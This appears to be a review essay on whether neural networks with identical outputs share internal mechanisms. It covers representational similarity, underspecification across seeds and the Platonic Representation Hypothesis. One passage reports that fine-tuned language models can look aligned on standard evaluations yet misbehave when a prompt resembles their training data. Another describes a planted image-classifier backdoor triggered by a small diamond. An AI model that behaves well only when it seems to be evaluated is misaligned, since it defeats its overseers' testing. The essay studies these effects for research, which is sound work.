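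Braun and colleagues tried this on a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. In one experiment they adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted digit to stay the same for every training image. This preserved the network's predictions on the training set but not necessarily its function. In a stricter experiment they used only changes that preserve the network's input-output map, and these also gave it a task-agnostic similarity matrix. Tests with noise gave much the same results as in the linear case. Rescaling neurons, duplicating them and adding idle ones did not change the network's sensitivity to input noise, but made its accuracy fall faster under weight noise. Duplication did the least harm, because noise in the two copies partly averages out.

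*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) works out how far the internal representation of a network with one hidden layer can change while its outputs stay the same. Each neuron adds a term to the similarity matrix. Rescaling a neuron by α multiplies its term by α², and an added neuron contributes a new term even if its outgoing weights are zero. With enough neurons, one could add copies of a different network's neurons with zero outgoing weights and scale them up. The similarity matrix would then correlate almost perfectly with that of the other network, and the outputs would not change.

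The range of possible similarity scores grows with the width of the hidden layer, up to a limit that is the same for every function the network could compute. If there are few test inputs relative to their number of dimensions, as is typical for images, the range at that limit is almost −1 to almost 1 for any reference. For 100 such images, a network needs at most 4,949 neurons beyond those its function requires to reach this range. A score is therefore no evidence about the function unless something else restricts which of the networks that compute the same function can result from training.

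In some cases, identical outputs do fix the internal representation. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two units includes networks whose function determines all their weights, up to reordering and rescaling neurons. Small changes to the weights of these networks preserve this property. If one of them computes the same function as another network of the same architecture, the two must have matching neurons in every hidden layer. Networks with this property contain no idle or duplicated neurons.

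The word "most" in their title refers to architectures, so it doesn't mean that most networks of a given architecture are identifiable. The same architecture can also include networks with no removable neurons whose weights can still vary continuously without changing the function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, reports experiments in which networks with wider layers were less likely to have this extra freedom, and deeper networks were more likely to have it.

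Identifiability is fragile here for the same reason as in the last layer. A neuron with a tiny outgoing weight hardly affects the outputs, but its activations can be large enough to dominate the similarity matrix. So even if a network is identifiable from its exact outputs, another network with almost the same outputs may have a very different hidden layer.

### Possible networks and trained networks

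None of these constructions shows which of the solutions permitted by equal outputs training would produce, and Braun and colleagues explicitly leave aside how a network would reach any given solution. Training favours some of these solutions over others. Many training methods, for example, penalise large weights, which favours solutions with the minimum weight norm. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, minimising the weight norm also gives ReLU networks a unique similarity matrix that doesn't depend on width, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the function.

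Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, give the clearest example of how trained networks can differ from other networks that fit the data equally well. They study deep linear networks that may differ in width and depth and receive differently transformed versions of the same data. Almost all of the weights that minimise the training loss give hidden layers that don't match between networks. But standard training takes finite steps on small random batches, which acts roughly like an added penalty on large gradients. Multiplying one layer's weights by Q and the next layer's by Q⁻¹ leaves the loss the same but changes this penalty. Minimising the loss and the penalty together makes every layer of one network match every layer of the other up to rotation and scale.

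The proof holds only for linear networks that reach an exact minimum, and Ziyin and Chuang list at least six ways to break the result. One is for a network's prediction errors to depend on the input, as they usually do in practice. They also note that gradient penalties and weight penalties often favor different balances between layers. So two networks with the same function could have different geometries because they were trained differently, even if training fixed the geometry of each.

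Theiss and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on XOR from random starting weights. They obtained six distinct solutions in two families, whose similarity matrices were nearly uncorrelated. The families match on the four XOR inputs but compute different functions on the points in between. The result therefore shows that ordinary training can produce different hidden layers for the same task, but not that it can do so for the same function. Solutions may vary less in larger networks and on harder tasks, as some researchers expect.

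The MNIST network shows why a possible solution shouldn't be assumed typical. Training from small random weights gave it a task-specific similarity matrix, and the elephants appeared only after Braun and colleagues ran a separate optimisation to produce them. Measuring how often networks with equal outputs differ internally requires comparing separately trained networks.

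## Whether agreement on a test set extends to other inputs

The identifiability theorems assume that networks give the same output on every possible input. Researchers only observe outputs on a sample, so comparing networks by their outputs requires assuming that agreement on the sample extends to other inputs. Sampling theory supports this assumption for new inputs of the same kind. For other kinds of input it has to be tested, and networks that score equally on a benchmark often behave differently outside it.

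### What a finite test can show

Suppose two networks give the same answer on all 10,000 items of a test set drawn at random from some distribution. If their true rate of disagreement on that distribution is p, the chance of seeing no disagreements is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so we can be 95% confident that the networks disagree on at most 0.03% of inputs from that distribution. For other sample sizes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items.

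The bound applies only to the distribution the test items came from. If a second distribution makes some inputs up to 1,000 times as common as in the first, the networks could disagree on up to 1,000 × 0.03% = 30% of inputs from the second. If the second distribution consists of inputs that the first never produces, there is no bound. For example, OR matches XOR on a test set that omits (1,1) but differs from it on that input.

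Separately trained networks rarely get near zero disagreements on a test set. If two networks disagree on 7% of 10,000 items, their true disagreement rate on that distribution is within about half a percentage point of 7%, so a larger test set wouldn't change the estimate much. How often they disagree on inputs from other distributions remains unknown.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In the best-known experiment on this question, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The 100 runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

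All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's own held-out items. On average, two models gave the same label on 93.1% of items. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 items and all were wrong on 526. Two models that give the same label are either both right or both wrong, so at an accuracy of 84% their error consistency must be at least about 0.74. That is close to the highest value Geirhos and colleagues found between two image classifiers.

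McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a data set built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This works for many ordinary pairs but fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Across the whole category of pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails, it ranged from 5% to 55%.

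Performance on HANS was reasonably consistent in the other five of its six main categories. Every model did well where the shortcuts give the right answer, and nearly every model failed on passives, where it had to decide, for example, whether "The senators were helped by the managers" implies "The senators helped the managers". Agreement on MNLI therefore extended to most of HANS but not to one kind of sentence, and nobody could have identified that kind from the MNLI scores alone.

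All 100 models also started from the same pretrained BERT weights. McCoy and colleagues expected the models to vary even more if pretraining were repeated too.

### Underspecification

The general name for this problem, underspecification, comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. A choice as arbitrary as the random seed may then determine how the network behaves on inputs from outside that distribution.

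They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, which has two unknowns: the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D for which that person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data, however plentiful, determine only that difference. A model with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and another with β = 1.2 and D = 1 both have a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 1.5%.

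To look for the same thing in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 from different random seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. They tested both groups on ImageNet, on heavily pixelated ImageNet images, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The brackets give the standard deviation across copies, in percentage points.

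| Result | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Accuracy on pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Pairs disagree on ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Pairs disagree on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

Across copies of ResNet-50, accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted images.

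On ObjectNet the copies had very similar accuracies, yet two copies disagreed on half of the images. This is partly because ResNet-50 is wrong on three quarters of ObjectNet, and two networks that are both wrong can easily give different wrong labels. ObjectNet also covers only some of ImageNet's classes, so the fairer baseline is the disagreement on ImageNet images from those classes alone, which was 24.5%.

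BiT's copies disagreed much less, but they all started from the same pretrained weights, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of a shared start.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a bias in the data that misleads every network alike. If doctors mark suspicious moles with ink before photographing them, any network that fits the photographs well will learn to rely on the ink, and all such networks will fail in the same way on unmarked moles. Networks misled by the same bias may well agree on unfamiliar inputs. Disagreement between networks trained from different seeds shows underspecification, meaning that the training data left open how to treat those inputs. Many researchers look for universality across seeds, so underspecification is the more serious problem for anyone who judges universality by outputs.

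### Separate basins

A difference on HANS is still a difference in outputs, and it could come from small differences in settings, as with the two threshold networks. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for a sign of it in the weights. They took the models of McCoy and colleagues in pairs and averaged their weights in varying proportions:

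θ(α) = α·θ_A + (1 − α)·θ_B, for α from 0 to 1

Here θ_A and θ_B are all the weights of the two models. The error of each blended network was measured on MNLI. If the error stays low all the way from one model to the other, the two models lie in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

There were no barriers among models that did well on the word-overlap part of HANS, or among models that did badly, but there were barriers between the two groups. Juneja and colleagues then used only MNLI data to sort the models into clusters by barrier height, and a model's cluster predicted its accuracy on HANS. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one mostly treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. The researchers found a similar split in models that judge whether two questions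 mean the same thing. During training, models near the middle of a cluster moved further into it, so longer training would probably not have brought the groups together.

To check whether the barriers just reflect a different numbering of the neurons, Juneja and colleagues tried to align the neurons before blending. Their method found that no reordering was needed, but they acknowledge that it may have missed some reorderings.

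The result links differences on unfamiliar inputs to a difference inside the networks, but it does not identify two mechanisms, because the descriptions of the two strategies still come from the models' answers on diagnostic sentences. The clusters also differed significantly in accuracy on MNLI itself, although all the models scored within about a point of one another. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes sorting the models by HANS score as essentially equivalent to sorting them by basin. This is slightly too strong, since Juneja and colleagues found a gradual relationship, with models near the edge of a cluster behaving somewhat like the other group.

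### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Since the BERT experiments, researchers have repeated pretraining as well as fine-tuning. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs to the existing one for each of five sizes of the language model Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard benchmarks was stable across seeds, with only two clear outliers. The individual answers were much less stable, and Cohen's kappa between the answers of two seeds settled at about 0.5. This is weak evidence of different mechanisms, because small models often have to guess, and guesses lower kappa whatever the models have in common. But it does show that similar accuracy is a poor guide to whether two models give the same answers.

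Much stronger models also disagree with one another. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compares language models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Any two models with accuracies above 60% gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the questions, and models with nearly equal scores also disagreed substantially. These models come from different developers, so the disagreement could have many causes besides chance in training.

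Some properties vary far more across seeds than accuracy does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often one can prove that no small change to an input will change a network's answer. Across ten seeds, the standard deviation of this measure was 28.8%. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier study of 50 ResNet-50 models whose ImageNet accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1%.

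*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) is the most direct successor to the BERT experiment, and it also includes interventions on the networks. Yang and Park trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so the models had to infer the map from the statements. The models differed only in their random seeds, and their final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another.

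Yang and Park then taught every model a new task, working out the angle between two lines that each connect two cities. The training examples took all four cities either from the Americas or from the rest of the world, and the test examples mixed the two regions. Median accuracy was 89% on new examples of the trained kind, but accuracy on mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the 278 models did no better on them than models that had failed to generalize. Transformers that learn to track a changing state can also match each other in training and then generalize differently.

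To find the cause, Yang and Park took two models that generalized badly and trained each to imitate one that generalized well. In one version, the weaker model copied the stronger one's output probabilities on ordinary pretraining text. In the other, it copied the activations of the fifth of six layers and kept copying them while learning the new task. Copying the outputs brought the models' predictions closer together, but accuracy on mixed examples stayed at about 7%. Copying the activations raised it to 28% and 27% in the two models.

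They repeated the activation copying with Pythia models, using invented facts that a model had to combine in pairs. The worst seed of the 160-million-parameter model rose from 22% to 40%. A control that only kept the model's activations near their own earlier values reached 26%. The method worked only in deep layers.

This is good evidence that two models' agreement on pretraining text doesn't determine how they will generalize after further training, and that something in their representations does. It is weaker evidence that outputs in general don't determine this. Copying the outputs raised the share of matching next-token predictions only from 81% to about 84%, so the models still differed on many ordinary inputs. Yang and Park also used standard distillation, which compares probabilities and gives little weight to improbable answers. Matching the logits might have worked better, since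 it transferred much more of a teacher's geometry in Nielsen and colleagues' experiments.

Recent work on AI safety has found differences between models that appear only in particular contexts. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after some remedies, such as mixing in harmless training data, models look fine on standard evaluations but still misbehave when a prompt resembles the original training data. Models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code still misbehaved when asked to format answers as Python strings. Well-meant data can have a similar effect. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), training Llama-3.2-3B on good examples about privacy led to misaligned answers on 31.2% of privacy questions, while broad alignment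 benchmarks showed no considerable increase in misalignment.

A behaviour that depends on an unknown cue is harder to detect by comparing outputs than the shortcuts HANS tests for. A researcher who suspects a shortcut can write test sentences that expose it, but an unknown cue could be almost anywhere in the space of inputs.

### Comparing functions from their weights

One response is to stop sampling inputs. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a score called tensor similarity, which compares two networks' functions from their weights alone. They want a similarity measure to meet three criteria:

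1. It should depend on the networks and not on a choice of test data.
2. It should not change when the weights change in a way that leaves the function alone, such as reordering the neurons.
3. It should be cheap enough to compute for large networks.

Comparing outputs on a test set fails the first criterion. Comparing two weight matrices entry by entry fails the second.

Their solution works for bilinear networks, which use multiplication in place of the usual non-linear rule. Each hidden neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them, and the layer's outputs are weighted sums of these products. Each output is therefore a polynomial of degree two, and its coefficients determine its value on every input. Comparing coefficients thus compares two functions on all inputs without running either network.

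Different weights can give the same coefficients. Suppose network P multiplies two numbers with a single neuron that computes x₁ · x₂. Network Q does it with two neurons, which compute (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², and its output is a quarter of their difference. Expanding the squares gives

[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²] / 4 = 4x₁x₂ / 4 = x₁x₂

The networks have different weights and different numbers of neurons, but the same polynomial. Tensor similarity first removes differences of this kind and then takes the cosine of the angle between the two sets of coefficients, which lies between −1 and 1. In the version that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prefer, the score for two networks with outputs A(x) and B(x) equals

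E[A(x)·B(x)] / √(E[A(x)·A(x)] · E[B(x)·B(x)])

where E is the average over all inputs x drawn from a standard normal distribution. An exact formula gives these averages from the weights, so there is no sampling error. P and Q score 1.

### The backdoor test

To test the score on a difference that ordinary data would not reveal, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. Their network had one bilinear layer and read digits from photographs of house numbers (the SVHN data set). After ordinary training, they trained it further on data in which a tenth of the images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label "9". The network learned to answer "9" on 96% of the images with the diamond. Its accuracy on clean images was still 85% on the training set and 81% on the test set.

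They saved copies of the network before and after planting the backdoor and compared every pair. The separation score Δ is the average similarity of pairs from the same group (both before or both after) minus the average similarity of pairs from different groups. A higher Δ means that a similarity measure distinguishes the two groups more clearly.

| What is compared | Δ |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
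| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all digits | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change better than comparing outputs on clean images did, and it showed that the change concerned the digit 9 without using any images. Comparing outputs on the right images worked best, but required knowing about the diamond. All the copies came from one training run, so the test doesn't show whether the score could pick out a backdoor among separately trained networks, which would differ in many other ways.

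### Still a functional yardstick

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues present the score as a tool for mechanistic interpretability and write that it verifies whether two sub-networks "execute identical internal logic". The score can only establish something weaker, because it is 1 exactly when one network's outputs are always the same positive multiple of the other's, regardless of the intermediate steps.

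On the input (3,1), P and Q both give 3. Setting Q's second neuron to zero changes its output to 16/4 = 4, whereas setting P's only neuron to zero changes its output to 0, so no intervention of this kind on P yields 4. A researcher who understood P would not find its neuron in Q. The two networks have different mechanisms, but their tensor similarity is 1. Tensor similarity compares whole functions rather than outputs on a test set, but it doesn't show whether networks with the same function work in the same way.

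Output matching could come closer to measuring mechanisms if researchers applied it to parts of networks. If the corresponding parts of two networks all compute the same functions, the networks share a procedure at the level of those parts. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest comparing paths through a network as a next step, but researchers would first have to decide which parts correspond.

For networks with several layers, the practical version of the score can be low even when the functions are equal. Ignoring every possible reordering of the inputs in a deep network's polynomial would take too much computation, so the algorithm handles each layer separately. Suppose one network computes x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another computes x₁x₂ first and then squares it. Both compute x₁²x₂², but working through the algorithm gives a similarity of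 0. A score of 1 still guarantees proportional functions, but a low score may only mean that two deep networks compute the same function in different ways. Handling layers separately therefore makes the score unintentionally sensitive to one kind of mechanistic difference.

Two networks with a tensor similarity slightly below 1 can still differ widely on some inputs, just as two networks that agree on a test set can differ on inputs outside it. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and another computes x₁x₂ + 0.14·x₃x₄. Their similarity is 1/√1.0196, or about 0.99, but when x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₃ and x₄ are 10, their outputs are 1 and 15. Such an input is so rare under a normal distribution that it hardly affects the average. Tensor similarity needs no data set, but it still weights inputs by a distribution, which may be unlike the inputs a network actually receives.

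Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small networks on nine kinds of input and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the networks' outputs on those inputs. The two measures had a correlation above 0.9 for eight of the nine kinds and 0.61 for the ninth. In the ninth, one of the four input numbers was always −10, so many of the weights had little effect on the answer.

The main obstacle to wider use is that most current networks apply functions that aren't polynomials. Examples are ReLU and, in transformers, softmax, which turns scores into proportions. A finite set of coefficients therefore can't describe the whole network, and the exact formula for the average doesn't apply. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues replace softmax in their transformers with a product of two linear patterns. They cite evidence that such models can perform about as well as standard ones, and they tested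 a two-layer version on ordinary text. But applying the method to an existing standard model would mean changing it into a different network, and they doubt that any measure could meet all three criteria for standard models.

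## Whether harder tasks leave only one solution

Inferring shared internals from shared outputs requires a reason to think that networks with the same outputs can't differ much inside. The strongest reason offered so far is that the tasks are hard. XOR is so easy that many different networks can solve it, but perhaps only one kind of network can recognise a thousand kinds of object or continue almost any text.

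### The contravariance principle

The contravariance principle, named by the philosopher Rosa Cao and the computational neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, is the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Many more networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background than can sort real photographs into 1,000 classes, so two networks that can sort the photographs are more likely to resemble each other. Cao and Yamins use the principle to explain why networks trained on photographs come to resemble the visual systems of primates. They count task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B, which makes the principle true almost by definition.

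Fewer solutions are not necessarily more alike. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on motor control, points out that a few very different solutions can be more varied than many nearly identical ones. Suppose five networks sit at 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10 on a scale of internal organisation. The average difference between two of them is 4.4. If a harder task eliminates the middle three, the average rises to 10. The largest difference was already 10, and removing solutions can't increase it.

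Tasks also test only outputs, so no test of XOR can separate networks A and B. A new task can separate them if the same hidden layer must supply the answers to both tasks. For example, a second output might have to compute a AND b from that layer. Network A already has an AND neuron, but network B can't compute AND this way because its hidden activations are identical for (0,0) and (1,1), which need different answers.

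With only two hidden neurons, the two tasks together fix the layer almost completely. If the outputs are weighted sums of the hidden activations h(x) plus constants, then

M·h(x) + c = (XOR, AND)

Over the four inputs, the right-hand side takes the values (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), which don't lie on one line, so the 2×2 matrix M must be invertible. Every two-neuron hidden layer that solves both tasks exactly is therefore an invertible linear map of network A's, plus a shift. This result fails if we add a third hidden neuron that fires when only a is on and has outgoing weights of zero. The layer then distinguishes the inputs (1,0) and (0,1), which A's layer doesn't, but both answers stay the same. The principle therefore needs a limit on spare capacity as well as a hard task, and Cao and Yamins do assume a fixed architecture size.

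### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose more broadly that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, such as text and images, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

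They give three reasons to expect convergence:

- **Multitask scaling.** Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, which is the contravariance principle applied to the number of tasks.
- **Capacity.** If there is one best representation, larger models are more likely to be able to express it, whereas small models settle for different approximations.
- **Simplicity bias.** Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and larger networks do so more strongly, so they should not use their extra room for idiosyncratic solutions.

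The multitask argument assumes that the tasks share a representation, as XOR and AND did above. The capacity argument assumes that a single optimum exists and that training gets close to it. It also depends on the simplicity bias, because a wider hidden layer can compute the same function with more geometries.

Huh and colleagues support the hypothesis with a proof about an idealised world. A network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. The best such network arranges its embeddings so that

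f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)·P(b))] + constant

The logarithm compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would if they were independent. If each has a probability of 10% and the pair has a probability of 4%, the ratio is 4 and the logarithm is about 1.39. These are frequencies of events in the world, so a network trained on images and one trained on text would end up with the same inner products, up to a constant. The proof requires each event to correspond to exactly one image and one text.

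For evidence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models on Wikipedia images and their captions. They scored each pair by mutual nearest-neighbour agreement, the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models' representations have in common. Better language models scored higher with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. This means an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, where chance would give about 0.1 among 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

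"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also lists other limits to its argument. An image can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a text may not capture the experience of a total solar eclipse, so images and text carry different information. Systems built for a single purpose may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality. Some of the convergence may also come from researchers, who often aim for human-like systems and choose designs that suit the available hardware.

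The Platonic hypothesis concerns embeddings and the similarities between them, not the steps that produce them. Two networks could arrange the same photographs alike but compute the arrangement differently, just as Quicksort and Mergesort return the same list by different steps. Barez and colleagues discuss universality and the Platonic hypothesis under one heading, but similar embeddings are not evidence of shared circuits. Huh and colleagues do cite findings that models with the same architecture often end up in the same loss basin once their neurons are reordered. However, the fine-tuned copies of BERT that Juneja and colleagues studied ended up in different basins even though they started from the same pretrained weights.

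### Biases that fit the world

Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, similarly concludes that any system that behaves intelligently must contain representations that reflect the structure of the physical world. No learner can deal with every possible image separately, so it has to generalise from the few it has seen. It will do this well only if its built-in tendencies, or inductive biases, fit that structure.

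This rules out learners without suitable biases, but it doesn't show that all suitable biases are alike. Two learners could both do well by using different regularities. Engineers also based the design of Poldrack's main example, the convolutional network, partly on biological vision, so some of its resemblance to the brain was built in.

### A proof for networks without spare parts

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco wrote in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) that theoretical guarantees of alignment under realistic assumptions were still lacking. Yamins and Nayebi have since proved a version of the contravariance principle for networks with no redundant neurons in *Contravariance Theory* (2026).

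Their proof starts with the effect of a layer's non-linear rule. Suppose a neuron in one network computes max(0, x) and its counterpart in another computes max(0, x − 1). The inputs to the rule, x and x − 1, differ only by a shift. But one output bends at x = 0 and the other at x = 1, and rescaling or shifting the outputs can't move a bend. So if two networks are linearly related both before and after a layer's rule, their neurons must bend in the same places, which means that individual neurons match. The guarantee covers only neurons that the layer must use to solve the task. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and every solution needs at least 600 of them, at least 60% must have a counterpart.

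If two networks match linearly at the last layer, their neurons must match in the layer before it, and in each earlier layer in turn. Two networks whose scores agree on every answer automatically match linearly at the last layer, so under these conditions equal outputs imply a shared mechanism, down to single neurons.

The conditions are strict. No layer may contain redundant neurons, and the weights must fall outside a set of exceptional cases. That set has probability zero if weights are drawn evenly from all possible values, but training doesn't choose them that way. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptions, and leave the question to future work. Near-matches are harder to handle than exact ones. If each layer could double the mismatch, ten layers could multiply it by about 1,000, and nobody has yet calculated how much each layer can amplify it in standard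 architectures.

Whether real networks lack redundant neurons is an open question. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that many layers use a fairly large share of their neurons, because language models keep improving as they grow, but they say researchers would need to test this by removing neurons or training narrower networks. Improvement with size shows that some of the added neurons are useful, but others could still be redundant.

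They also suggest that researchers can stop looking for the one right similarity measure, since on hard tasks a loose match implies a strict one. Their own results show that this is too optimistic for RSA and CKA, because duplicated neurons can change their scores. Researchers must first remove the effect of the copies.

Yamins and Nayebi cite a direct test by Huang and colleagues (2025), who trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on tasks of varying difficulty. Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more similar across random seeds but their weights more different. Yamins and Nayebi explain the difference in weights by reordered, rescaled, redundant and unused neurons. The similar dynamics support contravariance for what the networks compute, but this explanation suggests that harder tasks don't remove the redundant and unused neurons that the backward proof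 excludes.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give a vivid example of networks with matching outputs but different internals. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and returning the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every pixel, and the researchers can draw each hidden neuron's activations as a picture too.

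One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. An algorithm then varied the networks that generated the chosen images by changing their weights and adding neurons. One line of descent led to a skull, though nobody had set out to make a particular picture. Kumar and colleagues converted that network to a standard layered form, then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but new random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce pictures that look identical.

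In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are disorganised, and no symmetry appears until the output. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles the two sides of the skull separately, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another.

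Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink, and most changes left a recognisable, symmetrical skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke the symmetry. The published examples were chosen to show both networks at their best, but the researchers also released the full set. To check whether the disorder came from looking at neurons one by one rather than in combination, they also varied the weights in random directions, and the contrast remained.

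A defender of contravariance can reply that drawing one picture is an easy task, and the principle predicts that easy tasks have many solutions. The architecture also has far more neurons than it needs to draw the skull, since the converted Picbreeder network contains only 24 distinct activation patterns. And the two networks came from very different search processes, so the comparison doesn't show that two networks trained by gradient descent would differ as much. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network to draw two skulls, then four, eight and eventually trillions, but leave this to future work. They think the network might at some point discover symmetry, or might only become more fractured as its drawings improve.

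The objection is good, and the skull experiment is not evidence against convergence when networks train on many hard tasks. It counts more against the simplicity bias, because gradient descent found an untidy solution even though the tidy Picbreeder network is one setting of the same architecture's weights. But Huh and colleagues expect the bias to strengthen as networks grow, so one small network can't refute them.

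Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured as well. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three. GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake, but we can't determine from its correct answers whether it has one general procedure for adding or separate procedures that all work.

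### Correcting the similarity scores

The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis depends on similarity scores, which can be higher for large models by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that unrelated representations get a positive CKA score if they have many dimensions relative to the number of inputs. In the Platonic comparison, some models had eight times as many dimensions as there were image–caption pairs. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, which adds a second bias because more pairs give more chances of a high score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

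Their correction has four steps.

1. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, and compute the score again.
2. Repeat this many times, always taking the best pair of layers if the original score did so.
3. Find the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Replace the original score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ.

For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

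Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. They measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry therefore came from the models' size. Nearest-neighbour agreement survived because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours and items, not on the models' width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They regard this as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

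Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, dispute that the surviving agreement is local. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a 1,024-item collection, and in a collection that small, a photograph's nearest neighbours may be only vaguely related to it. With millions of items, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

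Enlarging the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million reduced the agreement between a vision model and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but it means that the models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Agreement stayed stable when measured on the nearest 1% of items instead. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the fall isn't just a by-product of the measure.

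On ImageNet photographs, agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that length, it was 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the largest differences among images, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA, which takes the full ordering into account.

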